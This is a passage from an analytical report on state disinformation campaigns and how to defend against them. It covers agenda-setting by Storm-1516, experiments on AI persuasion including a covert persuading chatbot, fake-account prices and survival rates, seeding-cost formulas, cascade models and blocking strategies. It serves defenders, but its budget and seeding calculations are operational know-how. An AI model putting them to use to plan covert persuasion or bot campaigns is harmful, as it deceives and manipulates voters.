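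That interval includes effects large enough to decide a very close election. For issue positions and perceived polarisation, the researchers could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations in all but one of 18 tests, but smaller ones remain possible. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which allows comparisons between different questions. Exposure to the posts was not randomly assigned, so other differences between heavily and lightly exposed users could have hidden an effect. People may also have scrolled past posts that appeared in their feeds, so the study measured only potential exposure. The most exposed people were committed Republicans, so the results provide little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

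### Changing what people talk about

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, raise a different objection to studies of this kind. Someone with no Russian posts in her feed may still have heard the same claim from a friend who put it in his own words. Suppose a campaign raises belief in a claim by 3 points among people who see its posts and by 2 points among people who only hear others discuss it. Researchers who compare the two groups will find an effect of only 1 point.

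Warren and colleagues therefore measured the discussion itself. They studied 11 stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. The stories falsely claimed that Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries including yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. The operation invents a story, places it online and pays influencers, who are its main seeds, to spread it until ordinary users repeat it. Viginum, a French government unit, examined 77 of the operation's stories and found no widespread use of fake accounts to amplify them.

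The stories were unusually easy to measure. As Linvill explains in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, nobody had been mentioning Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before, and nobody could discuss the story without using the word. The researchers counted all posts on X that mentioned the couple and worked out what share also contained a story's keywords. They did the same with Google searches. To find out whether people were talking more about corruption in general, they had a language model classify a random sample of 40,000 posts. The results are averages over the 11 stories:

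| | Four weeks before release | Week of release | Following week | Week after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts containing the story's keywords | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 1% | no clear difference from before |
| Posts implying that Zelenskyy is corrupt | 10% | 17% | no clear difference from before | no clear difference from before |
| Google searches containing the keywords | 0.1% | over 5% | 2.5% | just under 1% |

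Linvill rounds the 7.5% to 8%. Some of the posts with keywords must have mocked or debunked the stories. But the classifier put fact-checks in a separate category, and posts implying corruption still rose by nearly 7 points. The stories therefore seem to have added accusations, not just replaced old ones. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, yet over the whole period posts supporting the corruption theme outnumbered posts rebutting it by more than 27 to 1.

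A share of conversation also depends on how much everyone else is saying. X users posted about the couple roughly 75,000 times a day on average, so 7.5% of a typical week is about 39,000 posts. The quietest days had about 15,000 posts, and in a week at that level, fewer than 8,000 would have made up the same share. An operator who wants a large share can release a story when little else is happening.

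Each effect was brief, but Storm-1516 kept releasing stories, which Warren and colleagues compare to giving a patient regular doses of a drug. A rise of 6.8 points in 11 of the 78 weeks raises the average over the whole period by about 1 point, or roughly a tenth of the usual level. The 11 stories were only 17% of the operation's known output at the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the operation produced stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before.

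The study covers only 11 stories and has no comparison group, so it assumes that nothing else in those weeks made people talk about Zelenskyy's supposed purchases or corruption. This is plausible for words such as Cartier, but less so for corruption in general, because mentions of it sometimes surged when Storm-1516 had released nothing. Fake accounts may have written some of the posts, but the results were similar or stronger when the researchers left out the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The rise in searches also suggests that real people noticed the stories, although some were probably checking whether they were true.

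Warren and colleagues regard changing the conversation as an aim in itself because politicians pay attention to what their supporters discuss. They cite research on Twitter that found legislators were more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to set it. If a legislator sees many supporters discussing Zelenskyy's yachts, she may conclude that they oppose aid to Ukraine and vote against it, even if no supporter has changed their mind.

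Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine, and Meduza reports that JD Vance repeated another of the operation's stories. But the study did not measure whether the stories changed any politician's position, and politicians who repeat them may already oppose the aid. There is good evidence that Storm-1516 changed what people on X talked about, but whether it affected policy has not yet been established.

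### Persuasion by conversation

AI can change opinions much more than the 2016 posts appear to have done, at least when people agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people each had text conversations with a language model or a human. In three of the experiments, the conversation was about a British policy issue and typically lasted 14 minutes, and people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat about something non-political, ordinary online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13.

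The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. A campaign agent that leaves short comments under videos has little chance to use this advantage.

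In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7, so a conversation can change what people do as well as their stated opinions. But giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports on an experiment by Hause Lin's team in which six-minute chats moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. The methods differ, but the smaller figure fits the idea that people hold firmer views about candidates than about most policies.

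The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed many of the same people five to ten months later and found the change in attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures its effects on people who have no choice about being exposed to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's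 view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
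| 95% interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to work and money and later added prompts about the economy to the home page. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026.

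The covert mentions had a weak effect partly because they were rare, but even after adjusting for people who never got the message, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words of argument in the open chat. Timing also explains some of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert mentions were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's.

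Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might therefore lose them. Only whoever controls a chatbot can change its instructions, and an ordinary influence operation would first have to get strangers to talk to its personas. In the cases OpenAI described, most comments drew no reply.

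The 2016 study's tests on political attitudes could generally have ruled out an effect as large as that of an open AI conversation (0.2 standard deviations), but not one as small as that of the covert chatbot (0.034 standard deviations).

Persuasion may not require a back-and-forth conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that an interactive chat persuaded people much more than a single generic message written by AI. But participants in such an experiment have a message put in front of them, while people scrolling through a feed can ignore it.

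### Conversations and cascades

The total effect of AI conversations grows in proportion to the number of people who have them. If 1,000 people each have an open conversation like the one in the basic income experiment, about 210 more of them will support the side the chatbot argued for, at least immediately afterwards. In the model's terms, each conversation is an attempt to win over one seed, and the reach per seed is 1 unless that person passes the message on.

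In a cascade, by contrast, a better message that raises the average number of people each person passes it to from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles reach per seed from 5 to 10. Making conversations more persuasive has no comparable multiplying effect. Shared users don't reduce the number of conversations needed either. An operator can contact someone with accounts on four platforms through any of them, but still has to hold the conversation.

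People persuaded by AI might also persuade their friends. If each of the 210 reached an average of 0.8 others, and those people did the same in turn, the total would be 1,050. But a friend would hear only a sentence or two, whereas persuading the first person took several minutes and hundreds of words. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues report whether participants repeated the arguments to anyone, so their effect sizes cannot be used as the probability that a message passes along a link.

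### What a spreading model can count

A spreading model describes message repetition better than any other outcome, because an active person activates others by repeating the message. The model can also estimate how many people see a message by counting everyone with a link from an active person, provided that messages reach people mostly through follower links.

Talk about a subject is harder to represent. Warren and colleagues measured a share of posts, so a model would need to include how often each active person posts and how much everyone else posts. It would also have to let people lose interest, since most of the talk about Storm-1516's stories ended within a week.

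To measure changes in belief or action, a planner can weight each person by the chance that seeing the message changes their mind or their vote, then add up the weights of everyone who sees it. As long as one exposure is enough, adding seeds still brings diminishing returns, but the best seeds may change. Suppose one influencer's message reaches 10,000 committed supporters, of whom 1% might change their vote, and another's reaches 3,000 undecided voters, of whom 5% might. An operator who maximised reach would choose the first influencer, who gains 100 votes, over the second, who gains 150.

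The weights have to come from outside the model, and the available estimates are poor. The 2016 study did not detect an effect, the experiments on AI measured conversations that people were paid to have, and the results for basic income may not apply to a well-known candidate. Timing also matters, because the attitude changes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared within ten months. A defender can use a spreading model to estimate how many people will see or repeat a story, but she needs separate evidence to estimate how many will vote differently.

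## Estimating the seeding budget a defender should expect

A defender can use a short formula to estimate how many accounts an operator must buy to reach a given number of people:

N = P / (r × v)

Here P is the number of people to reach, r is the number of people each working account reaches, and v is the share of accounts that keep working for as long as the campaign needs them. To reach 100,000 people when each working account reaches five of them and half of the accounts keep working, the operator needs 40,000 accounts (N).

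The operator pays a price, a, for every account. An account that works also costs something to run, b, which covers upkeep and the content it posts. The total is

N × (a + v × b)

Buying 40,000 accounts at $1 each costs $40,000, and if half of them work and cost $10 each to run, the campaign costs $240,000 in total. The true figure would be a little higher, because accounts that fail partway through will already have cost something to run.

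AI mainly lowers b, because agents can write the posts and operate the accounts, though better-tailored posts may also raise r. AI has little effect on a, which depends more on phone numbers than on text. Its effect on v is uncertain. The Jerusalem Post quotes Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University as saying that agents can blend in and look more like human users, but only about a tenth of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its agents were operational.

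### The price of an account

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code from a text message, and vendors sell these codes to people who want to register fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduces an index that tracks the daily price of a code for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

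| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

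These prices cover only the code. An account with a history and real followers would cost more. Some codes also don't work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid the US average of $0.26 for every attempt, each success would cost $1.24 from the less reliable vendor and at most $0.29 from the other.

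The researchers also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The rise added 15 cents to the price of a WhatsApp code, which is unlikely to deter anyone. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local needs local numbers. The researchers suspect that influence operations caused the increase, although the price data don't show who the buyers were.

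### How many accounts keep working

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, report on an experiment in which a NATO research centre bought fake engagement to see whether platforms would remove it. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, more than 30,000 accounts supplied over 100,000 fake reactions of various kinds for about €252 in autumn 2025. The centre checked them again four weeks after the purchase. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that each platform removed accounts at a constant rate:

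| Platform | Removed | Still active | Equivalent removal per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 4% | 55% |
| X | 82% | 18% | 35% |
| YouTube, Bluesky | 55% | 45% | 18% |
| Facebook | 39% | 61% | 12% |
| Instagram | 22% | 78% | 6% |

The value of v therefore depends on how long the campaign lasts. At these rates, an operator on X would have 65% of the accounts left after one week but only 3% after eight. Accounts used to sell reactions to many customers are probably easier to spot than a persona used for one campaign, so personas may last longer.

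Failed registrations reduce v further. If 21% of Facebook registrations succeed and 61% of those accounts last four weeks, v is 13%. If 90% of registrations succeed, v is 55%. IntelEye's figure of about 10% is close to the lower value.

In 2019, NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* found that more than 95% of a sample of reported fake accounts were still active three weeks later. Platforms may have improved since then. In the second quarter of 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified about 300 accounts belonging to Matryoshka, a Russian operation that imitates news organisations. Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation "Matryoshka" is losing impact on social media* reports that X removed 73% of the posts the institute detected, while TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90%. These percentages are for posts, not accounts,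 and people may have seen many of the posts before the platforms removed them.

### Writing posts and running accounts

Before language models, operators paid people to write posts. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used press reports about Russian operations to estimate that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost per post across those ranges was $0.44. A language model could write one for $0.0006 to $0.024.

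Musser expected most operations to keep a human reviewer, which would make wages the main expense. Suppose a reviewer can check posts five times as fast as she can write them, and approves three out of four. Checking a post costs about 9 cents in wages and generating it costs about 1 cent, so each approved post costs about 13 cents. That is 70% less than a human-written post, which matches Musser's estimate of the largest likely saving. A model that produced a usable post only a quarter of the time could still save money if checking were more than about four times as fast as writing.

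Text has since become cheaper. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that GPT-4 output cost $120 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in early 2023, and that the comparable GPT-4.1 later cost about a fifteenth as much. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post, so a dollar buys about 3,000 posts at the later price. Puri also simulated several kinds of harmful campaign, including a disinformation botnet, and found that nearly all could run on consumer-grade hardware. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests 17 models from eight providers, models can write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at marginal cost.

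An agent that plans and keeps up an identity generates more text than it publishes. If it produced 5,000 tokens for every post, each post would cost 4 cents. Five posts a day for 30 days would cost $6, compared with $66 at Musser's price for human writing. But Musser cautions that maintaining accounts and finding ways to distribute content may cost some operations more than writing it.

### The cost of persuading one person

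An operator could instead try to win over existing users. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what this would cost. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then tested what it cost to get people to talk to a chatbot:

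| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change, in line with the 5 points. Nearly all the money was spent on getting people's attention. Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so if the AI were free, the cost per person persuaded would fall by $1.

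Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per person persuaded, which is more than chatbots. This assumes that an advertisement in real life keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey where people have to watch it, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The 1% figure was the lowest answer from 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per person, far less than any of the chatbot methods.

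Scale was another problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, only 73 wrote at least two statements in a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, although their experiments measured support for policies rather than votes.

Using persuaded users as seeds would be expensive. If each one reached five people, including herself, an operator would have to persuade 20,000 users to reach 100,000 people, which would cost about $1 million to $1.5 million. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the people they persuaded passed the argument on.

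### Chosen seeds and random seeds

An operator could raise r by choosing seeds well, but mapping the network costs money. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) ask how many extra seeds would make up for not having a map. Their 2018 draft of the paper cites an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months.

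Their theorem concerns the independent cascade in very large random networks. If each person passes the message to more than one other on average, randomly chosen seeds do at least as well as the best possible seeds, as long as there are slightly more of them. The number of extra seeds must grow with the network, but can grow arbitrarily slowly. If each person passes the message to one other or fewer on average, even the best seeds reach only a negligible share of the population. The comparison favours the best seeds, because the theorem assumes they are chosen with advance knowledge of exactly who will pass the message to whom.

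Random seeds do well because a message that spreads easily can reach one large group from any of its members. In the earlier example, where people pass it to an average of 1.5 others, that group is 58% of the population. Five random seeds all miss it only 1.3% of the time. In a simulated network of 1,000 people with the same average, seven random seeds did at least 95% as well as five ideal ones.

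Akbarpour and colleagues prove a similar result for networks in which a few people have very many contacts. Their example is a star-shaped network in which one person is linked to everybody else and each link works half the time. Seeding the person at the centre reaches half the population. Five random seeds will almost certainly all be at the edge, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of them passes the message to the centre, so they do nearly as well. This works only if influence runs both ways. If a celebrity on X follows none of her fans, they cannot reach her. The draft extends the theorem to one-way links, but only in a random network without celebrities.

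The theorem also relies on premise 3, so it doesn't apply to new accounts without followers. The choice of accounts still matters when a message spreads poorly, because an account with 10,000 followers will reach far more people than one with 100. However, an operator can usually see follower counts without a map of the network.

A partial map of the network may be enough. Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019), in *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, study a planner who starts trial messages from random people and observes who takes them up. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the square of the number of seeds, and hardly at all with the size of the network. In simulations on a Facebook network of 41,536 people at the University of Pennsylvania, 200 trials were enough to match the seeds a greedy method chose with the full map. The extra information was worth less with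 ten seeds than with two.

The method guarantees 63% of the best possible reach, minus a small fraction of the whole population. For a small campaign, this loss can cancel the guarantee. If the best seeds would reach only 1% of the population and the loss could also be 1%, the method doesn't guarantee any reach.

The strongest reason to think the choice of seeds matters is complex contagion, in which people need to learn from several others before they adopt something. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in 200 villages in Malawi, where targeting central farmers was important for spreading a new agricultural technology. The results fit a model in which many farmers adopt through complex contagion. Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds do badly in that case, because they seldom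 have contacts in common.

Suppose 10,000 people belong to 200 separate circles of 50 friends, and each person takes up a story after hearing it from two others. An operator who knows the circles can place two seeds in each of five circles and win over all 250 members. If the operator places the same ten seeds at random, then about four times out of five no circle gets two of them and nobody else takes up the story. Winning five circles on average takes about 50 random seeds, compared with ten targeted ones. If people need to hear the story from three others, nine targeted seeds can win three circles, while winning three on average with random placement takes about 100.

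Even so, 100 random seeds may cost less than finding out who belongs to which circle. A defender therefore shouldn't assume that an operator has chosen the best seeds, or that badly placed accounts are harmless. At higher thresholds, however, the number of random seeds needed soon becomes unrealistic.

### Scenarios for one audience

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. An operator wants to reach 100,000 people in a much larger audience, half of whom use two platforms. Each fake account is on one platform and has as many attentive followers as an ordinary user there. It reaches R people directly. By the earlier formula, with s = 0.5, each of them accounts for 1/(1 − R(1 + sq)) people reached, including that person. A working account therefore reaches R/(1 − R(1 + sq)) people in total.

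| Spread within a platform | Crossing probability | Reach per working account | Working accounts needed | Accounts bought if 50% work | Accounts bought if 10% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (R = 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 395,000 | 790,000 | 3,950,000 |
| Weak (R = 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.26 | 380,000 | 760,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Nearly self-sustaining (R = 0.8) | 0.1 | 5 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Nearly self-sustaining (R = 0.8) | 0.4 | 20 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

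How well the message spreads makes the most difference. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number of accounts needed by a factor of about 20 when few people carry the message across platforms, and by a factor of 76 when many do. Having more people carry it across cuts the number of accounts by a factor of four when R is 0.8, but by only 4% when R is 0.2. Survival changes the number of accounts bought fivefold in every row. The average Twitter post in Goel, Anderson and colleagues' study had an R of about 0.23, so the upper two rows are closer to an ordinary post.

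The number of followers per account could matter even more. If each account had a tenth of an ordinary user's following, every account total in the table would be ten times as large. If each had 100 times an ordinary user's following, the 395,000 working accounts in the top row would fall to 3,950.

The same figures show that a defender can add up separate platform budgets when messages spread weakly or nobody carries them across platforms. Suppose she ignores crossing, calculates a budget for each platform and counts each person only once. With R at 0.2, she gets a total of 400,000 working accounts, which is at most about 5% too high. With R at 0.8, she gets 25,000, which is 25% too high if crossing is weak and five times too high if it is strong.

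A defender should estimate how many accounts a campaign must buy separately for each platform, because platforms remove accounts at different rates. At the four-week removal rates above, a campaign that wants 1,000 accounts still active on each of X, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram must start with about 10,700 in total, more than half of them on X.

The money depends on different assumptions. The next table prices the scenario that needs 20,000 working accounts, using the US average of $0.26 for each account bought and three possible costs of running a working account for a month:

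| Monthly running cost per working account | Total if 50% work | Total if 10% work |
|---|---|---|
| $66 (human-written posts) | $1,330,000 | $1,372,000 |
| $6 (an agent that plans its posts) | $130,000 | $172,000 |
| $0.05 (generated posts and nothing else) | $11,000 | $53,000 |

Lower account survival adds about $42,000 in every row, because the operator has to buy 160,000 more accounts. This raises the total by only 3% with human writers, but almost fivefold with the cheapest AI text. Removing accounts therefore raises an operator's costs by a larger proportion as AI makes content cheaper.

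These totals leave out the time it takes to gain followers. If each account cost $6 a month to run and had to post for five months before the campaign, that would add $30 per account.

### Networks that platforms have removed

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, as Nitzberg (2026) reported in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. The match with the 200,000 accounts needed in one scenario above is a coincidence. Only about 200 of the accounts X found had posted about American AI and energy policy. If all 200 worked and had ordinary followings, they would reach about 50 people in the weakest scenario and 4,000 in the strongest.

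Arthur Zhang's *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (2026) notes that X did not explain how the rest of the accounts were being used, and describes two earlier networks of similar size. Dominican Republic Post's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026) covers a smaller removal in October.

| Removal | Main accounts | Other accounts |
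|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2019, China | 936 | about 200,000 |
| Twitter, 2020, China | 23,750 | about 150,000 that amplified the main accounts |
| X, August 2026, China | about 200 posting on AI and energy | about 199,800, use not stated |
| X, October 2026, Iran, Russia and China | more than 13,000 across three operations | none reported |

The October operations averaged about 4,300 accounts each. If all of these accounts worked, each operation would reach between about 1,100 and 87,000 people under the scenarios.

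The true seeding budget could be larger or smaller than the number of accounts a platform announces it has removed. That number can include accounts that never posted. In 2019, for example, Twitter said it was suspending the larger group before the accounts became "substantially active". The number also leaves out accounts that failed at registration, accounts the platform had already removed and any it never found.

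The size of a network also doesn't show how many people paid attention to it. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so one post could matter more than thousands of others.

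The largest figure comes from Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who said in January 2026 that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts, which would be enough for any scenario in the table. But Bier was describing accounts that flood search results with pornography during political unrest to keep people in China from finding news of it. These accounts can succeed without anyone adopting a message, so reach per seed is the wrong measure for them.

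## Defending one platform or several

A defender can make an operator's seeds less effective by getting a correction to people before the story reaches them, removing accounts that spread it, or slowing it down, for example by persuading a platform to stop recommending it. In the mathematical version of this task, called influence blocking, a defender with a limited budget chooses whom to warn, or which accounts or links to cut, so that as few people as possible take up the story.

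### Racing a story with a correction

*Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2011) extends the independent cascade to two competing messages. A false story starts from one person. After some delay, the defender notices it and recruits a fixed number of people to start spreading a correction. People adopt whichever message reaches them first and never switch. If both arrive in the same round, they adopt the correction. Finding the best people to recruit is NP-hard. The greedy method keeps its 63% guarantee if people always accept and repeat the correction, or if both messages have the same chance of passing along each link.

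Otherwise, returns can increase. Suppose a false story goes from its source to Farid and Gina, either of whom would pass it to Hana. If people believe corrections but never repeat them, correcting Farid saves only Farid, because Hana still hears the story from Gina. Correcting Gina as well saves two more people. If people always repeated corrections, Farid's correction would reach Hana in the same round as Gina's false story and take precedence, so correcting Farid would save two people and correcting Gina as well would save only one more.

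Neither condition for the guarantee is likely to hold in practice. Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage and fear, so these posts spread more than calm ones.

In simulations by Budak and colleagues on a network of 12,814 Facebook users in the Santa Barbara area, the most important factor was how soon the correction started. When the correction started a fifth of the way through the story's spread and people always repeated it, one recruit saved 90–95% of those who would otherwise have taken up the story. When the correction spread only as readily as the story, ten recruits saved 72% on average. When the correction started 70% of the way through, no method of choosing recruits saved many people.

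He, Song and colleagues (2011), in *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model*, proved the 63% guarantee for a version of the linear threshold model in which the two messages can differ in strength. Their simulations on a network of about 15,000 physicists are less encouraging. The operator's seeds were the best-connected people, and both messages started at the same time. He and colleagues counted how many seeds the defender needed to cut the story's reach to about a tenth, up to a limit of 1,000:

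| Operator's seeds | Story's reach with no correction | Defender's seeds | Story's reach with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 23 | 7 |
| 10 | 213 | 199 | 21 |
| 100 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 5,836 | 1,000 | 4,846 |

In the last three rows, each of the defender's seeds stopped about one person from taking up the story. A campaign with thousands of personas would be closest to the bottom row, where using as many seeds as the operator cut the reach by only 17%.

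He and colleagues also found that recruiting the best-connected people had essentially no effect, whereas Budak and colleagues found that it often worked well if the correction started early. The results may differ because of the number of sources. A correction from popular people can overtake a story that one person started, but the operator in He and colleagues' comparisons had at least 50 seeds, so the defender needed to know where those seeds were.

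### Removing accounts

Removing an operator's accounts often has little effect at first, because the accounts' audiences overlap. In the earlier example, the teacher, the nurse and the shopkeeper together reach 13 people. The shopkeeper reaches seven of them, but removing him lowers the total by only one, because the teacher and the nurse already reach all his followers. Removing the teacher next lowers it by six.

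Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking*, study a harsher measure. They leave the seeds in place and ask which audience members a platform should block to stop them from passing the story on. In their example of nine people, one seed reaches 7.66 people on average, and blocking the best-placed person cuts this to 3.

The best choice is often less obvious, because a story can go around a blocked user. In the same example, blocking one person saves only that person if another route is open, but saves 4.66 people if the platform has already closed that route. The benefit of blocking one user can therefore grow as the platform blocks others, so the greedy method loses its guarantee. Xie and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard and that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best answer in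 every network.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* that cutting links is easier in the linear threshold model, where returns diminish. In an equivalent version of the model, found by Kempe and colleagues, each person keeps at most one incoming link. The story then has at most one route to each person, so a second cut on the same route gains nothing.

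### When the operator answers the defence

These methods assume that the operator has chosen the seeds and will not change them. Suppose three influencers have 100,000, 90,000 and 80,000 followers, with no overlap. The operator can afford to hire one, and the defender can persuade one to refuse. If the operator has committed to the largest, the defender can reduce the campaign's reach by 100,000 people. If the operator can wait and hire the next largest, the defender can reduce it by only 10,000.

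Jia and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender blocks accounts first and the attacker, seeing which are blocked, picks the best remaining seeds. To make the problem manageable, they count only the seeds and their direct contacts as reached. Their exact method starts with a list of possible attacks, finds the best defence against them, works out the attacker's best reply to that defence, adds the reply to the list and repeats. It stops when the attacker's best reply does no better than the attacks already listed. This method is too slow for even moderately sized networks, so they also developed approximations.

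A defender doesn't necessarily benefit when an attack is hard to plan. *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018) analyses a similar game and finds that computing the attacker's best plan is NP-complete. To choose the best protection, the defender has to predict that plan, so she faces the same difficulty.

Both games take place on a single network. *Containing rumors spreading on correlated multiplex networks* (Xian, Yang and colleagues, 2019) models two platforms with the same users, but without an operator who responds. It scores each person by multiplying their number of contacts on one platform by their number on the other, and blocks those with high scores. Someone with 50 contacts on each platform scores 2,500, while someone with 90 and 10 scores 900, so the method favours blocking people with many contacts on both. This usually contained rumours better than blocking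 people at random, but did no better when most people had similar numbers of contacts and the numbers on the two platforms were unrelated.

A real defender would struggle to copy the method used by Xian and colleagues, which blocks each person on both platforms at once. The companies would have to know which accounts belong to the same person. In one set of tests, the researchers blocked between 20% and 80% of all users, which no platform would do to stop a rumour.

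### Two platforms, one of which acts

Suppose that platforms A and B each have an R of 0.8, meaning that each person reached passes the message to 0.8 others on the same platform. A then halves its own R to 0.4, perhaps by recommending suspicious posts less, and B does nothing. Let a be the reach of a seed on A and b the reach of a seed on B. With s as the share of shared users and q as the crossing probability, as before,

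a = 1 + R<sub>A</sub>a + sqR<sub>B</sub>b

b = 1 + R<sub>B</sub>b + sqR<sub>A</sub>a

The first equation counts the seed on A, the people she reaches on A with everyone who follows from them, and the people she reaches on B with everyone who follows from them. Solving the pair gives these values for reach per seed:

| Crossing | Before | A acts, seed on A | A acts, seed on B | Both halve R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
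| Strong (sq = 0.2) | 25 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Weak (sq = 0.05) | 6.25 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| None | 5 | 1.7 | 5 | 1.7 |

With strong crossing, A's action cuts the reach of a seed on B by three quarters, because much of the spread on B depended on messages that went to A and came back. With weak crossing, reach falls by only 17%, and with none it doesn't fall at all. In every row the operator does better by moving to B. To reach 100,000 people from B after A acts, the campaign needs about 15,800 seeds instead of 4,000 if crossing is strong, and 19,200 instead of 16,000 if it is weak.

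Staff at A could easily overrate their success. With weak crossing, each seed on A originally reached 5.2 people on A. After the operator moves to B, each seed on B reaches only 0.17 people on A. Staff at A would see reach per seed on their platform fall by 97%, while the campaign's total reach per seed has fallen by 17%.

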